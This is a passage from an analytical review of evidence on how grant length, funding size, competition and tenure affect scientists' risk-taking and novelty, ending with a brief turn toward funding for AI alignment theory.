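| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Of these shifts, only the two falls in speed and the increase in ongoing projects when grants are larger are statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On average, a longer grant did not make professors noticeably more willing to take risks.

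The length of funding had a larger effect on willingness to take risks among professors with tenure than among those without. The difference was about 10 percentage points for each log point of extra length (a 2.7-fold increase), or about 7 percentage points for each doubling.

Myers and Tham conclude that longer grants encourage risk-taking only among tenured professors. However, in one of their estimates, doubling a grant's length raises the share of tenured professors who choose riskier projects by about 3 percentage points and lowers the share among everyone else by about 3.6. This implies that much of the difference between the groups comes from those without tenure becoming less likely to choose riskier projects.

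One explanation for the difference is that a longer grant postpones the need to renew funding but not the tenure decision. An assistant professor who is due for that decision in three years will face it then even with a seven-year grant. A tenured professor has no such deadline and can use the extra years to recover from a failed project. Job security and longer grants may therefore each have a larger effect when a scientist has both. This fits Manso's theory, in which protection from early failure encourages exploration only if the researcher still has a chance to use what they learned.

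This explains why professors on probation might ignore the length of a grant, but not why anyone would become more cautious when it is longer. Myers and Tham's figures imply that professors on probation barely respond, and that most of the fall is among those outside the tenure system. They may become more cautious because the total amount stayed the same as the length changed. A grant of $500,000 pays $250,000 a year over two years but only $50,000 a year over ten, so the longer grant might feel less secure to someone whose salary depends on grants. Myers and Tham did not test this explanation.

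Myers and Tham also could not assign tenure at random. They accept that tenured professors' reputation or other resources might explain the result, since these professors tend to be older and better known. The survey is good evidence that tenured professors respond differently to longer grants, but weaker evidence that tenure is the reason.

The effects are also small for any change a funder is likely to make. In 2015, part of the NIH began offering an award that was about 30% longer than an R01 and about 15% smaller. Myers and Tham estimate that switching to these terms would raise the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects from 59% to 60%, and lower it from 47% to 45% among those without tenure. By the estimate above, HHMI's move from five-year to seven-year terms, a 40% increase, would raise the tenured share by about 1.4 points if the total money stayed the same. Shifts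 of around 10 points require going from one end of the survey's range to the other, for example by adding eight years or nearly $2 million.

### How much money professors would give up for time

In another part of the survey, an anonymous donor offered each professor a choice of two grants. One lasted two to five years and had a stated amount. The other lasted six to ten years, and the professor had to say how large it would need to be for the two to be equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant depends on its amount *A* and its length *D* in this way:

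value = *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ)

The closer γ is to 1, the more a professor values money relative to the length of the grant. The best estimate was 0.77, so a 1% increase in money is worth more than three times as much as a 1% increase in length. For an average grant of $782,000 over three and a half years, the typical professor would give up about $57,000, or 7%, for one more year. The figure falls to about $34,000 without the tenth of professors most willing to trade money for time. Myers and Tham put the price of an extra year at roughly $50,000.

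These are small sums to give up for something that funders regard as valuable. By the same formula, the typical professor would give up only about 19% of the money to double the length of a grant, and about 8% to make it 30% longer. The NIH award cut funding by 10% to 20%, but unlike the imaginary donor, the NIH also promised more flexibility and less paperwork. Some scientists welcomed the exchange, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

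Professors may care little about the length of any one grant because they expect to win others. Those who found it easier to raise money were less interested in extra time, and so were those whose work needed more funding. More risk-averse professors valued extra time more. A funder that makes its grants longer but smaller could therefore attract more cautious applicants, although most such funders want less cautious ones.

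Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for what the winners do. Their evidence about winners is stronger, because they measured how winners said they would respond. For applicants, they measured only preferences and did not observe anyone deciding whether to apply.

### Do scientists do what they say?

Professors can say in a survey that they would take more risks without having to take any, and many may think the answer sounds admirable. This could make the 53% in the table too high. It would not by itself create a difference between long and short grants, though, because professors who saw either kind had the same reason to exaggerate.

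The survey could also miss real effects. A professor who answers in a minute may not imagine how they would feel in the fourth year of a seven-year grant, when an idea has failed and there is still time to try another. Because everyone had to pick exactly two changes, the survey recorded only their priorities. A professor who would mainly use a long grant to enlarge a current project and work more accurately, but would also take a few more risks, would not be counted as taking more risks. Professors also decided for themselves what "riskier" meant.

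The response rate was only 3.3%. Myers and Tham handled this well by randomly varying the rewards and reminders they sent, which moved the completion rate from about 1.9% to 4.5%. They found no sign that including people who needed more encouragement would change the results. They also checked professors' reported salaries against public records where these existed, and most were close. This shows that respondents were paying attention, though people can report their salary accurately and still predict their own behaviour badly.

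Azoulay and colleagues' comparison of HHMI and NIH scientists measured what the scientists did, but it could not separate the effect of longer grants from the effects of HHMI's other conditions. The small effects in the survey are compatible with the much larger differences in that comparison, but they suggest that longer grants alone are unlikely to explain those differences.

The survey also makes HHMI's extra money a poor explanation for why its investigators moved away from their earlier subjects. Professors who imagined larger grants were more likely to enlarge their existing projects and, if anything, less likely to begin unrelated ones. The money could still explain why HHMI investigators published more highly cited papers. HHMI's other terms remain possible explanations, because Myers and Tham's imaginary grant let everyone choose their own projects and had no renewal rules. Their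 results therefore cannot show what happens when a funder forgives failure, or what extra years are worth to a scientist who must stick to a plan.

Longer grants may also help by making research teams more stable, which has little to do with attitudes to risk. Researchers told Myers and Tham that such grants would let them offer longer contracts to students and staff. Myers and Tham cite research by Tham and colleagues, partly based on tax records, which found that funding gaps disrupt laboratories' spending and make it harder to keep skilled people. A scientist who expects to lose a trained team when a grant ends has reason to avoid projects that need the same team for seven years. But the findings on funding gaps do not measure how many scientists would choose different projects without them.

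### Winners and losers at the European Research Council

Grants from the European Research Council (ERC) provide evidence of how scientists behave under real funding. They last up to five years and, in the period studied, paid up to €1.5 million to early-career scientists and up to €2.5 million to established ones. Winners propose their own topics and choose their own teams. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) found in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* that applicants with a record of novel research were less likely to win, and that the grants increased novelty only among early-career scientists.

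The detailed estimates come from the study's earlier version, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022). The change of title makes sense because the study measures risk only indirectly, through novelty. The study counted a paper as highly novel if it ranked in the top 1% of its field and year for citing pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Pairs of journals from distant fields counted for more. About 14% of applicants had published at least one highly novel paper in the five years before they applied.

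The study's estimates imply that a record of novel work would reduce an applicant's chance of funding from 10% to about 7%, when compared with applicants who have similar numbers of publications and highly cited papers. The penalty was larger for early-career scientists, but Franzoni and Veugelers report that those at leading institutions faced no penalty. Scientists with both novel and highly cited papers did better than most applicants, but worse than those with only highly cited papers.

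Veugelers and colleagues estimated the grants' effect by comparing how successful and unsuccessful applicants changed between the five years before they applied and the five years after. The estimates for established scientists are precise enough that the grants are unlikely to have affected them as much as they affected early-career scientists.

The clearest comparison for early-career winners is with losers who reached the second round, where about half of applicants succeed. If a winner and a loser each started with a 14% chance of publishing a highly novel paper over five years, the study's estimates imply that the winner's chance would rise to about 17% and the loser's would fall to about 11%. About 60% of the measured effect comes from the fall in the losers' chance.

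If losing a grant competition makes scientists more cautious, part of the apparent benefit of winning is harm that the competition did to the losers. The usual reading of such comparisons overlooks this because it assumes that the winners would have behaved like the losers without a grant. A funder that gave every early-career scientist a modest, dependable grant might prevent the losers' retreat without producing the winners' smaller gain.

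The result for early-career scientists is also fragile. It disappears when Veugelers and colleagues count papers in the top 5% for novelty, or when they use a measure based on unusual rather than new combinations of journals. It is statistically significant in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences. Five years is also a short follow-up for grants that may last five years, especially since HHMI investigators took four or five years to outperform their peers.

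Later work on the ERC is no more encouraging. *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?* (Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz, 2025) compared funded and unfunded applicants from 2014 to 2020 using several other measures, and found no significant increase in novelty. A study summarised by IZA, a labour economics institute, compared applicants just above and just below the funding line and found that winning did not significantly raise research output overall, though it did for early-career physicists. A wider comparison that followed applicants for nine years did find an increase. The difference may be partly because applicants near the line benefit less from a grant than the strongest ones, or have other ways to pay for the same work.

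The ERC findings and the survey do not necessarily conflict, because they rest on different comparisons. In the survey, longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, while ERC grants changed the work of early-career scientists but not that of established ones. Myers and Tham asked what a few more years would add to a grant that the professor already had, whereas Veugelers and colleagues compared people who won a large, prestigious grant with people who did not.

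An ERC grant can also help an early-career scientist get a permanent job because, as Veugelers and colleagues point out, employers and other funders treat it as a sign that the winner is good. The grant may supply some of the job security that the untenured professors in the survey lacked. Established scientists usually already have secure posts and other funding, so another grant changes their position less. On this view, both studies are consistent with the idea that security and funding work together, but neither tests it directly.

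### Steady money without a competition

If rejection makes scientists cautious, universities might get more novel work by funding them without a competition. Researchers can compare the two approaches in Japan, where professors can use both competitive project grants and block funding, which universities pass on without judging a particular proposal. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) combined a survey of Japanese research projects with a measure of how novel the resulting papers were.

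On average, papers from competitive grants were more novel than papers from projects with block funding. The research team had expected the opposite, because reviewers favour safe plans and winners must then deliver what they promised. But among assistant professors, women, and researchers outside the country's seven top universities, projects with block funding produced the more novel papers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that reviewers are more willing to trust unusual ideas from high-status applicants. A senior professor at a leading university can win a grant for a strange idea, while a junior colleague may have to save such ideas for funding that doesn't require review. This is consistent with the ERC's larger penalty for early-career applicants and its leniency towards those at leading institutions.

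The study cannot show that block funding made anyone more adventurous, because the same professor may propose an exciting project in a grant application and pay for routine work with block money, or do the reverse. Differences in the papers' novelty would then reflect how scientists divide their projects between the two sources, and the total amount of novel work might be the same if one source disappeared. Even so, the differences by status are a reason not to judge a funding system by its average effect. A country that moved all its block funding into competitions might get more novel work from senior professors and less from everyone else.

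In *Public Funding of Universities*, Toivanen (2026) argues that a country needs both base funding and competitive grants. Base funding, his term for money that universities can expect to keep receiving whatever the quality of their next research, gives them the stability that slow and uncertain work requires. It also pays for the people and buildings that hardly anyone could compete for grants without. Competitive grants then direct extra money to promising ideas and give tenured professors a reason to keep doing research. Toivanen makes this economic argument without testing it, but it addresses a weakness of tenure in Manso's theory, that a secure job does not by itself reward later success.

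Toivanen also objects to judging grants only by what winners do afterwards. The hope of winning may lead scientists to improve their work years before they apply, or persuade students to choose a scientific career. Comparing winners with losers misses these benefits because both groups had the same hope. The comparison would also miss the harm if scientists avoid bold projects for years to build a safe record, because both groups will have done so before the study begins.

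### Paying scientists to change subject

Funders can influence what scientists study by asking for a particular subject. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won clean-energy grants from the US Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with similar scientists who did not. After the award, the winners' papers moved closer to the subject of the grant than the other scientists' papers did. The shift was largest for ARPA-E, the energy research agency that tries to bring new people into the field. It was smaller for the National Science Foundation's general calls, which leave the choice of subject more open.

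Some of the winners may already have been planning to switch to a new subject, since they had applied for money to work on it. But this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because grants pay for the staff and equipment that a new subject needs.

The new subject need not be riskier than the old one. But the study suggests that money can change research, despite the small effects Myers and Tham found. It seems easier for funders to move scientists towards a stated goal than to get them to take more risks by changing the length of a grant.

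### Which terms have had a separate test

The evidence about HHMI's terms taken one at a time is uneven.

| Term | Best separate evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer grant | Myers and Tham's random, imaginary grants | Small effects, with more willingness to take risks only among the tenured |
| More money | The same survey | Larger ongoing projects, and perhaps fewer new directions |
| Forgiving early failure | Ederer and Manso's laboratory game | The threat of an early end reduced exploration |
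| Secure job | Comparison of tenured and untenured professors in the survey | Longer grants appealed more to the tenured, but tenure was not random |
| Freedom to change projects | No clean test | Unknown |
| Expert feedback | No clean test | Unknown |

The best tests among scientists have been of grant length and size, but they used hypothetical grants. Forgiveness of failure has been tested well with real payments, though only in the laboratory. The freedom to change projects may be the most important gap in the evidence, because it matters a great deal in Manso's theory and funders could offer it at little cost.

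The ERC studies do not fill these gaps because they compare having a grant with not having one. They estimate the effect of the whole award on people who had already chosen to apply.

### A trial that could settle the question

A randomised trial could separate the effect of better terms on scientists' behaviour from their effect on who applies. A funder would invite many eligible scientists to apply, offering a random half of them a three-year grant and the other half a seven-year grant with the same money per year. Reviewers would judge all the applications by the same standard without knowing which offer each applicant had seen. The funder would then unexpectedly extend the grants of a random half of the three-year winners to seven years, and let every winner revise their plans before starting.

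Suppose that 30% of the scientists who applied for three years of funding and got three begin a project that outside experts consider unlikely to succeed. The figure is 36% among those who applied for three years but got seven, and 48% among those who applied for seven and got seven. The first two groups answered the same advertisement, so the 6-point difference between them is the effect of the terms on behaviour. The last two groups have the same terms, so the 12-point difference between them comes from the longer grant attracting different people.

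At the same time, the funder could also randomly let half of the winners change projects without permission, and promise half that their first renewal would depend on whether their attempts were sensible rather than on how many papers they published. If it assigned each term independently, every winner would provide evidence about all the terms. The funder could also see whether the terms work better together, as Manso's theory predicts for forgiveness and the freedom to switch.

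A seven-year grant pays more than twice as much in total as a three-year one at the same annual rate, so the trial needs to vary the amount of money separately from the length of the grant. Toivanen proposes that funders randomly raise or lower the budgets of successful projects by a certain percentage, since nobody knows a project's exact cost in advance. Doing this in the trial would help show how much of any benefit from a longer grant came from the extra money.

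Job security is harder to randomise, because universities will not award tenure at random. But a funder could guarantee the salaries of a random half of the untenured grant winners for several years after the grant ends. If the guarantee made them respond to longer grants as tenured professors do, that would be much better evidence that security itself matters than comparing tenured and untenured researchers.

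Experts who did not know each winner's terms would measure risk by estimating each project's chance of success before anyone had results. Winners would also report each year which projects they had started, changed or abandoned, so the trial would include the unpublished failures that citation studies miss. The funder would keep these reports away from the people deciding on renewals. The project choices would give a first answer within a year or two, but the trial would need to run for at least ten years to show whether the riskier projects led to better science.

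The number of scientists a trial needs depends on how large an effect the funder hopes to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who start a risky project, the funder would need about 385 people on each set of terms. Detecting a rise of 2 points, which is closer to what the survey suggests for realistic changes, would take almost 10,000 on each. Only the largest agencies could run a trial of that size. A smaller trial could still show whether changing several terms at once has an effect anywhere near as large as HHMI's results suggest. Testing whether tenured and untenured scientists respond differently takes about four times as many people as testing for an average effect of the same size.

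Myers and Tham considered a field experiment too expensive for their study. At the median grant of $300,000, even 770 grants would cost $231 million. But a large agency would spend most of that money on research anyway, and the extra cost would come mainly from the longer terms, the salary guarantees and the follow-up.

Many funders that experiment with random selection use it only to choose among applications near the funding line. Toivanen recommends this because reviewers cannot reliably tell the lowest-ranked winner from the highest-ranked loser. Comparing applicants who win and lose such a draw is a good way to learn what a grant does, but it cannot show which of the grant's terms is responsible, and the losers may still become more cautious. In the trial described here, everyone in the main comparison would receive a grant.

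In *Designing Scientific Grants* (2024), Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser favour staged grants, in which a scientist typically receives more money only after a review. A trial could compare these with a guaranteed seven-year grant.

Some of the institutions needed for such a trial already exist. In 2024, the UK's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, set up a Metascience Unit that runs experiments on its own funding methods, according to IFP, a US think tank. IFP argues that such units should have the authority to require trials across an agency's programmes. Toivanen adds that funders should ask all applicants in advance for permission to use their applications and follow their careers, so that researchers can study unsuccessful applicants as well as successful ones.

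## Whether fewer highly cited papers after tenure mean more risk or less effort

Nobody has randomised job security among scientists, so the evidence on tenure comes from what professors publish before and after they receive it. Economists publish fewer highly cited papers after tenure, which Brogaard and colleagues interpreted as a sign of less risk-taking. Tripodi and colleagues found that highly cited papers also become rarer after tenure in the 15 disciplines they studied, but they consider this consistent with professors taking more risks.

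### Output before and after tenure

Tripodi and colleagues combined seven data sources. The main one was staff lists covering 314,141 academics at US universities that award PhDs. They found 44,054 people whose title changed from assistant professor one year to associate professor the next. They kept those whose title changed between 2012 and 2015, so that they could follow everyone's publications for five years before and after the change. They left out the humanities, where books often count for more than articles, and particle physics, where publication records look unlike those in any other field. After some further checks, 12,611 professors remained.

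A change of title is an imperfect sign of tenure because some universities grant tenure separately from promotion. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, acknowledges this. But two large universities also supplied personnel records that show directly who has tenure, and the trend in output there changed at the same point.

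On average, professors publish more each year until the year before tenure and then stay close to that peak. This holds at higher- and lower-ranked universities, and for people who got tenure six to 14 years after their PhD. But output falls after tenure in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. In the other ten disciplines, including biology, chemistry and physics, it stays high. Most of these ten rely on laboratories, with larger teams, more grants and more papers written with students and junior researchers.

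Very few professors stopped publishing after tenure, and across all fields far more doubled their output than stopped. Most in the laboratory disciplines published more papers per year after tenure than before, while most in the other five disciplines published fewer. Professors' publication rates also became more alike as tenure approached and then spread out again. The deadline seems to push people towards a similar level of output, after which some speed up and others slow down.

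Steady output in laboratory fields is weaker evidence of steady effort than it seems. A biologist's students and postdoctoral researchers need papers for their own careers, so the laboratory may keep publishing even if its head works less. Tripodi and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only papers on which the professor was the last author, but laboratory heads are usually the last authors on their trainees' papers too. Mathematicians and sociologists have less help, so their output probably reflects their own effort more closely.

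### Fewer hits and more novelty

After tenure, a smaller share of professors' papers were hits, and the number of hits generally fell too. But when Tripodi and colleagues compared papers by the same professor and allowed for differences between subfields, a paper was about 1.6 percentage points more likely to count as novel after tenure. When they allowed for differences between journals instead, the increase was 0.7 points. More than half of the increase therefore seems to come from a change in where professors publish. That change could result from exploring, since a chemist who takes up a biological problem will probably write for different journals.

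They also looked at when each professor's most cited and most novel papers appeared. A professor with 20 papers before tenure and 30 after would have a 60% chance of writing the most novel one after tenure even if novelty were spread at random, so they shuffled the scores among each professor's papers 100 times and compared the real timing with the shuffled timing. The most cited paper tended to come earlier than chance would predict, and the most novel paper later. Kellogg Insight reported that professors "almost always" published their most novel paper after tenure, but the study found only a tendency.

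The number of papers abruptly stops rising around tenure, while novelty rises gradually with no obvious break. If job security made professors bolder, one might expect novelty to rise faster after the decision. The lack of a break does not rule out that effect, because new projects take years to reach print and professors who expect to get tenure may start exploring early. But novelty would also rise gradually if scientists simply became more adventurous with experience.

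Tripodi and colleagues describe the link between tenure and novelty as a correlation and do not claim that tenure causes novelty. Tripodi went further in the Physics World article *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, saying the results show that "tenure allows scientists to take more risks". Franzoni and Veugelers also think job security is the likely reason for the link, because it protects researchers from the worst consequences of a failed project.

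### Researchers who had no tenure decision

To check whether the pattern is specific to tenure, Tripodi and colleagues compared their professors with researchers in other kinds of job. They matched about 1,500 professors with people who had finished a PhD in the same subfield and year but did not have tenure by the end of the study. They also matched professors with researchers who had moved to Britain, Germany or France after a US PhD, and with researchers at US government organisations such as national laboratories. At the two universities that supplied personnel records, they compared tenure-track professors with staff whose posts could not lead to tenure.

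Publication rates in all of these groups changed smoothly, without the same sharp turn. The government researchers' most cited papers were also equally likely to come at any point in their careers, as earlier research had found for scientists in general, whereas those of tenured professors tended to come early.

This is good evidence that something unusual happens around tenure, but it does not show that tenure changes how people work. Universities tend to promote people after a productive spell or a famous paper, so highly cited papers would peak just before tenure even if tenure had no effect. The comparison researchers would show no such peak because their records were not lined up around a promotion of this kind. A fairer comparison would track the scientists who moved to Europe before and after they won a permanent post there.

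The comparisons are also limited to how much people published and when their most cited papers appeared. They do not show whether work by researchers at national laboratories or in Europe became more novel over the same years. Comparing novelty across these groups matters most for risk-taking, because without it, the rise in novelty could be something that happens to most scientists in mid-career.

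### Counting hits and flops

Universities cannot easily tell a professor who tried something difficult from one who did not try very hard. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) model this problem in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*. In their model, the scientific community sees what researchers discover but not how hard they worked or how risky their projects were. Rewarding discoveries encourages effort but discourages risk, because safer projects are more likely to produce a discovery. Studies of tenure based on publication records face the same difficulty, since those records don't show effort or risk directly.

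One way to separate the two explanations is to count flops as well as hits. This table uses invented numbers to show what might happen to a professor who had 10 hits and 20 flops in every 100 papers before tenure.

| Per 100 papers | Hits | Flops |
|---|---|---|
| Before tenure | 10 | 20 |
| After tenure, with more risk and the same effort | 12 | 30 |
| After tenure, with less effort and the same risk | 6 | 28 |

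More risk spreads the results out, so there are more hits and more flops. Less effort makes papers worse in general, so there are fewer hits and more flops. Flops increase by a similar amount in both cases, so the change in hits is what distinguishes them. The figures are per 100 papers because a professor who writes fewer papers will usually have fewer hits even if nothing else has changed.

Riskier work can also reduce the number of hits, which weakens this test. Suppose the professor replaces 40 ordinary papers with 40 long shots, of which one is a hit and 28 are flops. The other 60 papers still have six hits and 12 flops, so the total is seven hits and 40 flops. Hits have fallen from ten to seven although the professor is working just as hard. The change could even be good for science, if the one hit among the long shots is worth more than the four ordinary hits it replaced.

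Two further signs could help distinguish risk-taking from reduced effort. Risky projects should produce a particularly large increase in flops. They should also do better among the very highest-cited papers than among ordinary hits, because researchers attempt them in the hope of an exceptional result.

### What the test suggests about economists and HHMI investigators

Between the second and tenth years after tenure, the economists' output of papers fell by 15% and their home runs by 35%, while their bombs rose by 35%. Per 100 papers, they had about a quarter fewer home runs and nearly 60% more bombs. In the simple case, more risk produces more of both. Home runs fell, so either the papers became worse in general or the economists attempted long shots that rarely succeeded.

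We would expect riskier research to produce a large rise in bombs, but a modest decline in quality could produce one too. Bombs were probably rare to begin with among economists in leading departments, so a few more would be a large percentage increase. The most highly cited papers are more informative. Over the whole decade after tenure, papers in the top 5% by citations fell by about 52%, compared with 55% for the top 10%. If economists had given up ordinary hits for a few exceptional ones, the top 5% should have fallen by much less. Brogaard and colleagues also found no increase in new co-authors, journals or subject areas. These findings point more towards less effort, or less time for research, than towards greater risk.

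A lucky run before tenure could also explain why researchers have fewer highly cited papers afterward, even if their effort didn't change. But the effect of luck should fade fairly soon after the decision, and the economists' hits kept falling for a decade. Luck is harder to rule out in the study by Tripodi and colleagues, which followed researchers for five years after tenure.

After scientists became HHMI investigators, top papers made up a larger share of their work, while the share of flops hardly changed. More risk alone should have raised both shares, so their papers probably also improved for other reasons, such as the extra money. Tenure also protects scientists from early failure, but top papers became less common after it. One difference is that HHMI later reviews its investigators' achievements, whereas tenured scientists mostly face no such review. The contrast therefore fits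 Manso's argument that protection works best with a reward for later success. It is only weak evidence, though, because HHMI also chose its investigators differently and gave them far more money.

Tripodi and colleagues did not include flops in their main results, so the test cannot be applied to their study in the same way. Their evidence for greater risk is mostly a rise in novelty, which is too small to explain much of the fall in hits. The share of novel papers rose by 1.6 percentage points, so between one and two of every 100 papers are now novel when they would have been conventional. Even if those papers had no chance of becoming hits, a professor would lose only about one hit in 60. Professors may be taking risks that do not show in their reference lists, but the study has no direct evidence of this.

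### Novel papers take longer to win citations

Some papers written after tenure may also become highly cited only later. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked citations to 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They measured novelty as they later did for the ERC, by looking for journal pairs that no earlier paper had cited together. Only 11% of papers had such a pair, and the most novel 1% of papers in each field counted as highly novel.

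Highly novel papers were more likely than papers with no new pairs to be in either the top or the bottom tenth by citations. If 10% of papers with no new pairs fall in each group, the estimates imply that about 11.4% of highly novel papers are in the top tenth and 11.1% in the bottom tenth. Their odds of being in the top 1% were 57% higher. This supports the idea that novel papers are riskier, though the difference is modest for most papers.

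The fall in hits after tenure is also harder to explain by novelty when citations are counted over a long period. Over 15 years, highly novel papers had more hits than ordinary ones, so a shift towards them should eventually raise the number of hits. At first, though, it should lower the number, because Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were less likely to be in the top 1% when citations were counted for less than three years. From the fourth year they were more likely to be there, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage.

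One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann on a new way to image brain tissue. A cutting device inside an electron microscope shaved thin slices off a block of tissue, and the microscope photographed each newly exposed surface. This made it possible to trace the connections between individual nerve cells automatically. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. It was not among the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012, so a study that stopped counting after five years would not have identified it as highly cited.

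Tripodi and colleagues compared each paper with others from the same year and subfield, so later papers are not at a disadvantage simply because they are newer. But this comparison does not correct for novel papers collecting citations more slowly than others. For professors who got tenure in 2015, the last papers in the study are from 2020, and some of those could still become hits. However, novelty rose only slightly after tenure, which limits how much of the decline in hits slow recognition can explain. Slow recognition is even less likely to explain the decline among economists, because hits fell just as much for those who got tenure earliest, whose papers had the longest to collect citations.

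The results can also depend on where novel papers appear and who cites them. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers owed their success to citations from other fields. Within their own field, they were less likely to be among the most cited for the first seven years and never gained a clear lead. The average impact factor of their journals, a standard measure of how many early citations a journal's papers collect, was also about 17% lower than for comparable papers. Brogaard and colleagues counted only papers in leading economics and finance journals, so they may have missed some successes of this kind.

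### Changing subject

Scientists who change subject are usually cited less, an effect that Hill and colleagues call the "pivot penalty". Franzoni and Veugelers report that this penalty seems to have grown over time. If professors change subject more often after tenure, they could produce fewer highly cited papers even if they work as hard as ever.

The pivot penalty may not come entirely from exploring. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer suggested that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer might explain some of it, and that the research had given too little attention to the benefits of changing subject. But some evidence points to a similar penalty long before tenure could weaken researchers' incentives. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people applying for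 a PhD in a new discipline were less likely to get in. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional papers. The admissions penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline, which suggests that part of the penalty comes from being an outsider.

These students took a risk without any visible increase in great successes, much like the professor with the long shots. Other kinds of exploration seem to produce more hits. Franzoni and Veugelers describe research by Foster and colleagues, which found that papers on previously unexplored chemical relationships were more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to fail. On average, the reward was too small to make up for the risk. The assumption that more risk means more hits therefore holds only for some kinds of research.

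Tripodi and colleagues could track topic changes for 8,963 professors who had at least five papers before tenure and five after. About two-thirds took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Almost all kept working on at least one earlier topic. Papers on old topics declined after tenure in every discipline, so new topics kept total output high in laboratory fields.

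Some of this would happen around any date. A topic counts as new if the professor had no papers on it in the five years before tenure. Splitting a scientist's career at any arbitrary year would also show some topics starting after that year and older ones gradually ending. Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, also found that scientists who began their careers more recently switch topics more often. Without the same figures for researchers outside the tenure system, we can't tell whether two-thirds is unusually high.

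Surprisingly, among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic were more likely to be hits than papers that continued an old one. This could be consistent with the pivot penalty. Tripodi and colleagues suggest that professors move when their old topics are running out of good questions, so a new topic can do better than the old one would have done, even if changing subject generally reduces citations.

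Their method of identifying topics may also have left out the worst attempts. A paper that shares no references with the professor's other papers is not assigned a topic. Suppose a chemist publishes one disappointing paper on batteries and returns to catalysts. If the battery paper cites a separate literature, it does not count as a new topic. If the first paper goes well and the chemist writes four more on batteries, all five count. The new topics in the comparison therefore include a larger share of the successful attempts than of the failed ones. Hill and colleagues may also have included larger changes of topic, while many of the professors' new topics could be close to their old ones.

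Hits became much rarer even among papers that continued a topic from before tenure, so changing subject cannot explain that decline. Less effort could explain it, and so could topics running out of good questions. Professors are also likely to keep the topics on which they have had most success, and part of that success will have been luck, so some decline would be expected anyway. Papers on old topics did become more novel after tenure, so professors were not just repeating themselves, but this alone does not show that they were taking bigger risks.

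### Spreading work across more topics

An earlier study, *Academic tenure, risk-taking and the diversification of scientific research* (Franzoni and Rossi-Lamastra, 2017), also found that tenured scientists broaden their research. It followed 562 scientists over 15 years, sorted their papers into themes with a text-analysis program, and measured how evenly each scientist's papers were spread across themes. The measure, Blau's index, is one minus the sum of each theme's squared share of the papers. A scientist with eight papers on one theme and two on another scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32, while one with five, three and two papers on three themes scores 0.62.

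Scientists' work was more diverse when they had tenure. The analysis compared the same people over time, but other changes that come with a longer career might still explain the increase. This increase is consistent with the finding that professors add new topics after tenure without giving up their old ones.

It is unclear whether diversification counts as taking more risk. Investors spread their money across many companies to reduce risk, and a scientist with three separate projects is likewise less exposed to the failure of any one of them. A professor who spends ten years on a single hard problem may be taking a much bigger risk, yet would score close to zero on the diversification index. Diversification is better evidence that scientists explore than that they accept a higher chance of failure.

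Working on a wider range of topics can also reduce citations. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared biomedical researchers with themselves at different times. A one-standard-deviation increase in specialisation was associated with about 26% more citations per paper. The association was weaker for experienced researchers but never became negative. Professors who broaden their work after tenure may therefore publish fewer highly cited papers because they are less specialised, even if they take no more risks and work just as hard.

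### Unpublished failures, other duties and age

Counting flops only works if people publish them. A chemist whose main experiment fails may still get a minor paper out of it, but a mathematician who spends three years on a proof that does not work may have nothing to publish. If tenured mathematicians take on harder problems, they might write fewer papers and have fewer hits with no increase in flops, just as they would if they had lost interest. Mathematics is one of the fields where output falls after tenure, which could mean that professors in these fields have more freedom to slow down, or that their failures are less visible.

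The evidence from economics is slightly more informative, because published bombs increased. Abandoned projects cannot explain that increase, though they could explain part of the fall in total papers.

Tenure often also changes professors' service, mentoring and administrative duties, as Tripodi and colleagues point out. A lack of time for research and laziness look the same in the publication record, but they call for different remedies. If professors lack time, fewer committees might help them write better papers, while stronger rewards for research might only persuade them to neglect their other duties. "Less effort" in the two-tail test therefore means less effort on research, for whatever reason.

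Age is hard to separate from tenure because most people get tenure at a similar age. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008) found that professors' output rises quickly until about 40, more slowly until 50, and then stays level among those who remain active. Many professors receive tenure around the time of the slowdown at 40. But that slowdown is gradual, and the peak that Tripodi and colleagues found moves with the date of tenure, so age is a poor explanation for the sudden change in output.

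Age is a better explanation for the rise in novelty, which shows no sudden change. Zeng and colleagues found that scientists who often switched topics early in their careers tended to publish less overall, while those who often switched later tended to publish more. An experienced scientist may have the knowledge, contacts and reputation to try a new subject more easily, with or without a permanent job. If the work of scientists who moved to Europe or to national laboratories became just as novel at the same age, tenure would probably not be the reason. The publication records that Tripodi and colleagues used to compare output could be used to check this.

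## What the findings imply for speculative alignment theory

None of the main studies of tenure and grants covered researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Some of their work is speculative theory, meaning conceptual or mathematical research on advanced AI, and its value is uncertain and may take years to judge. Charities and governments fund much of it through grants and, like the NIH and HHMI, must choose the terms. Alignment researchers have argued about those terms, but there seems to be no published study of whether longer or more flexible funding changes what they work on.

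### Two research questions

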